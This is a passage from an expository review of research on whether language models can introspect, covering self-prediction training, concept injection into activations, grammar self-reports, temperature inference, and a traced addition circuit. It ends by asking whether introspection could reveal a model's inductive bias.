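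Finding the cause would require models that differ in only one of these respects. Researchers could train two architectures on the same data, or one architecture on two datasets, and measure how well the models' forecasts match the resulting differences in accuracy. They could also ask for forecasts on tasks such as parity or tracking five objects, where proofs and training experiments have located some of the limits, but a correct forecast might only reflect text about those tasks in the model's training data.

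## Tests of whether models can observe their own processing

Researchers test whether models can observe their own processing, and not just predict their accuracy. They compare a model's reports with measurements of its internal states, or change those states and ask the model what it detects.

### Why a correct self-report proves little

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer because it was trained to do so, without needing to inspect anything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets out two conditions that a test of introspection should meet.

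One criterion for whether a model can observe its own processing is privileged access. A model that reports that it judged a film review to be positive hasn't shown privileged access, because anyone who read the review could have guessed that judgment.

The other condition is second-order representation, which means that one of the model's internal states represents another. Singh and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal vector becomes too long. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs.) Such a rule could detect tampering reliably, using information that isn't in the input. But it only connects a long vector to a sentence, and nothing in it represents the vector as a state of the model. An accurate report can therefore meet neither condition, or have privileged access without second-order representation.

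### Asking models about grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. They measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence of a minimal pair to the other. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

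If the model assigns S₁ 20 times the probability of S₂, its direct preference is log 20, or about 3. The other measure is a metalinguistic self-report, in which the model answers a question about language, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The researchers compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2", and averaged over both orders of the sentences to cancel any preference for the first option.

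If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. But this could also happen just because the two models differ. A fair test therefore compares the model with a nearly identical one, which Song and colleagues could do because their OLMo models included versions that differed only in their random initial weights.

On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of a very similar model about as well as they matched its own. The result was the same when models had to choose the more likely next word, including in random strings of words that had no right answer.

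The models did understand the questions. They usually picked the grammatical sentence both when asked and when the researchers compared probabilities, and those with at least 70 billion weights did better when asked. The grammatical knowledge a model can state therefore seems partly separate from the knowledge it uses to write. If so, asking a model about its grammar is a poor way to discover the preferences that minimal-pair tests measure. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary models might give a different result.

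### Predicting one's own short answers

Training produced a more positive result in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Models had to answer questions about what they would say, without writing it out first. For example, a model might have to name the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

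Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same examples and tested both on kinds of prompts absent from those examples.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

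Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o to change some of its answers, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The models failed when the answer was long. They could predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, no better than by always guessing the most common result. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would change its answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

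Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In a single pass, a model might work out "Fuji" internally and then extract the second letter. It could not compose a whole review that way, which would explain the failures. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but argue that it needs no second-order representation, because the model only processes its intended answer further. Song and colleagues object that the two models were not nearly identical, so some of the advantage may reflect ordinary differences between them.

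Self-simulation would be of limited use for finding errors, because a model that is going to get a parity question wrong would simulate the same wrong answer. Binder and colleagues note that whether an answer is true depends on facts the model can't access directly.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed models' internal states directly, so that he knew what a correct report should contain. The method, called concept injection, has three steps:

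1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector that roughly represents dust.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add a multiple of the vector to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, identified the concept, and did so before mentioning the word. The last requirement excluded cases where the model inferred the concept from its own output, for example after writing about dust.

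Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In some failures, the concept still affected the answer. For example, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection.

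In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the inserted word, the model more often answered that the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model's earlier activations partly caused its answer.

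Lindsey concludes that these models have some "functional introspective awareness", but that it is very unreliable. He did not directly demonstrate second-order representation, and suggests that an anomaly-detection mechanism might explain the reports of injected concepts.

### Unusual prompts and easy clues

Singh and colleagues tested the anomaly explanation on open models, since nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's activations. In some trials, they made no injection and instead began the prompt with a line such as "You are obsessed with sushi." A model that reacts to anything odd might report an injection in these trials, but one that recognises injections should not. The table shows how often two models reported an injection when their only options were "injection" and "no injection".

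| Model | Nothing changed | Real injection | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |

Gemma reported injections far more often after an obsessive prompt than after a real injection. But neither of the answers offered described an obsessive prompt, so the models may have picked the closer one. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, prompt manipulation. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40.2% of real injections to injection and 37.6% to the prompt. It attributed only 17.3% of obsessive prompts to injection, so it could distinguish the two to some extent but could not reliably identify an injection. With another wording, it performed close to chance.

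These results don't settle what Claude does. Lindsey found that Claude could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while it read the sentence, so it does not simply mistake injections for text. But he did not include trials with a strange prompt, which would distinguish detecting an injection from detecting something odd.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injecting a vector into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, made it more inclined to answer "yes" to any question, including factual ones whose answer is no. A test can avoid this bias by applying the injection to one sentence in a list and asking the model which one it was. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues did this in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), using nine sentences and OLMo 3 32B. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when the injection was at layer 0 and 37.7% when it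 was at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

The injection leaves an obvious trace, which makes the high score less impressive. A linear probe on the model's activations found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. Even on an untrained network with random initial weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could report such a trace without any broader ability to inspect its processing. Their probe does not show which information the model used.

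In another kind of test, a model predicts labels that researchers have calculated from its activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models sentences labelled by whether the resulting activations were high or low along some direction, then asked the models to label new sentences. The models did well, but Singh and colleagues found that a classifier with access only to the initial token vectors did at least as well, so the labels could be predicted from the words alone. When Singh and colleagues used a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label.

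The same problem appeared in a study of conflicting beliefs, where a prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations represented the true or the false answer. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% to 57% for a classifier that received only two names, such as France and Rome.

### The case for a weaker sense of introspection

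Singh and colleagues' criticism applies to a strong notion of introspection, and some researchers think a weaker one is more useful. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Gemini did not meet this definition when it claimed to have read its poem about elephants aloud several times, which was impossible. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating how human writers describe their work.

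Their positive example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Gemini, running at a low temperature, correctly inferred the low setting from its text, which the setting had made consistent and predictable.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text to someone who looks at a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever. The paper would count a model's self-report as introspection only if the model's method were more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. In its experiments, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature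 no better than other models did. Reports this unreliable would be a poor example even of the weaker kind of introspection, which doesn't require an advantage over outsiders.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, provide a stronger test. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with a hidden set of random preferences. One character, Gregor Samsa, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The model learned only from examples of choices, and then had to state the preferences as numbers in a separate conversation. It could not guess them from common sense or infer them from choices in the same conversation.

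The model learned to make the intended choices before it could report its preferences accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the overlap was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. This suggests the accurate reports drew on the same stored information as the choices.

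A report of this kind may be enough for someone who needs to know how a model will decide, whether or not it involves second-order representation. But we can't assume that a given model's reports are accurate. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion weights also learned to choose well, yet their reports tended to be the opposite of their actual preferences.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds 36 and 59 with how it actually adds them. They traced the calculation by identifying features, which are patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning, and following how some features activate others.

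The model uses two paths in parallel. One adds approximate values, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using what is in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths. They found no sign of the procedure the model described, although their tracing method captures only part of what a network does.

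The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas gradient descent shaped how it adds without requiring it to describe the method.

The difference matters for predicting the model's errors. If its explanation were accurate, mistakes should occur mainly when there is something to carry, but the two paths could also produce them without a carry. For example, if the model's rough estimate for 42 + 53 were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is ten too low. This is an inference from the circuit, and the researchers did not test it.

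People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when asked. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation. Like the model's account of carrying, these explanations describe a sensible way to reach the result instead of what happened. Human introspection is therefore an imperfect standard for models, though researchers can check a model's account against its activations far more thoroughly than they can check a person's.

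### Would accurate introspection reveal an inductive bias?

None of these experiments tests whether a model could discover its own inductive bias by introspection, so what follows is inference. Even a perfectly accurate view of its own states would probably not be enough to reveal the bias. Concept injection adds something to the activations that a model can in principle detect, but an inductive bias often shows in what is missing, because it determines which alternatives the model never represents.

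In the oatmeal example, a learner that prefers simple rules might hold only the rule that all bowls are bad. A complete and truthful report of its internal state would include that rule but not the three others that fit the same six bowls, because the learner does not represent them. The report also would not show whether the rule came from the data or from the learner's preferences, because a different learner could have reached the same state from much more evidence.

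Some effects of a bias leave traces in a model's internal states. For example, better introspection might reveal a letter count that is present in the model's middle layers but missing from its answer. A model might also detect that its attention is spread thinly over a very long input and lower its confidence. In these cases, introspection would usefully show that a particular answer is unreliable, but it would not identify the whole class of problems on which the model fails.

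Identifying that class requires comparing the learner with others that have different biases. Researchers have done this by changing the spread of a network's initial weights or by training the same architecture on shuffled languages. A model that could train other networks could run such comparisons itself. It would then learn about its bias as an outside researcher does, and would not need privileged access to its own processing.
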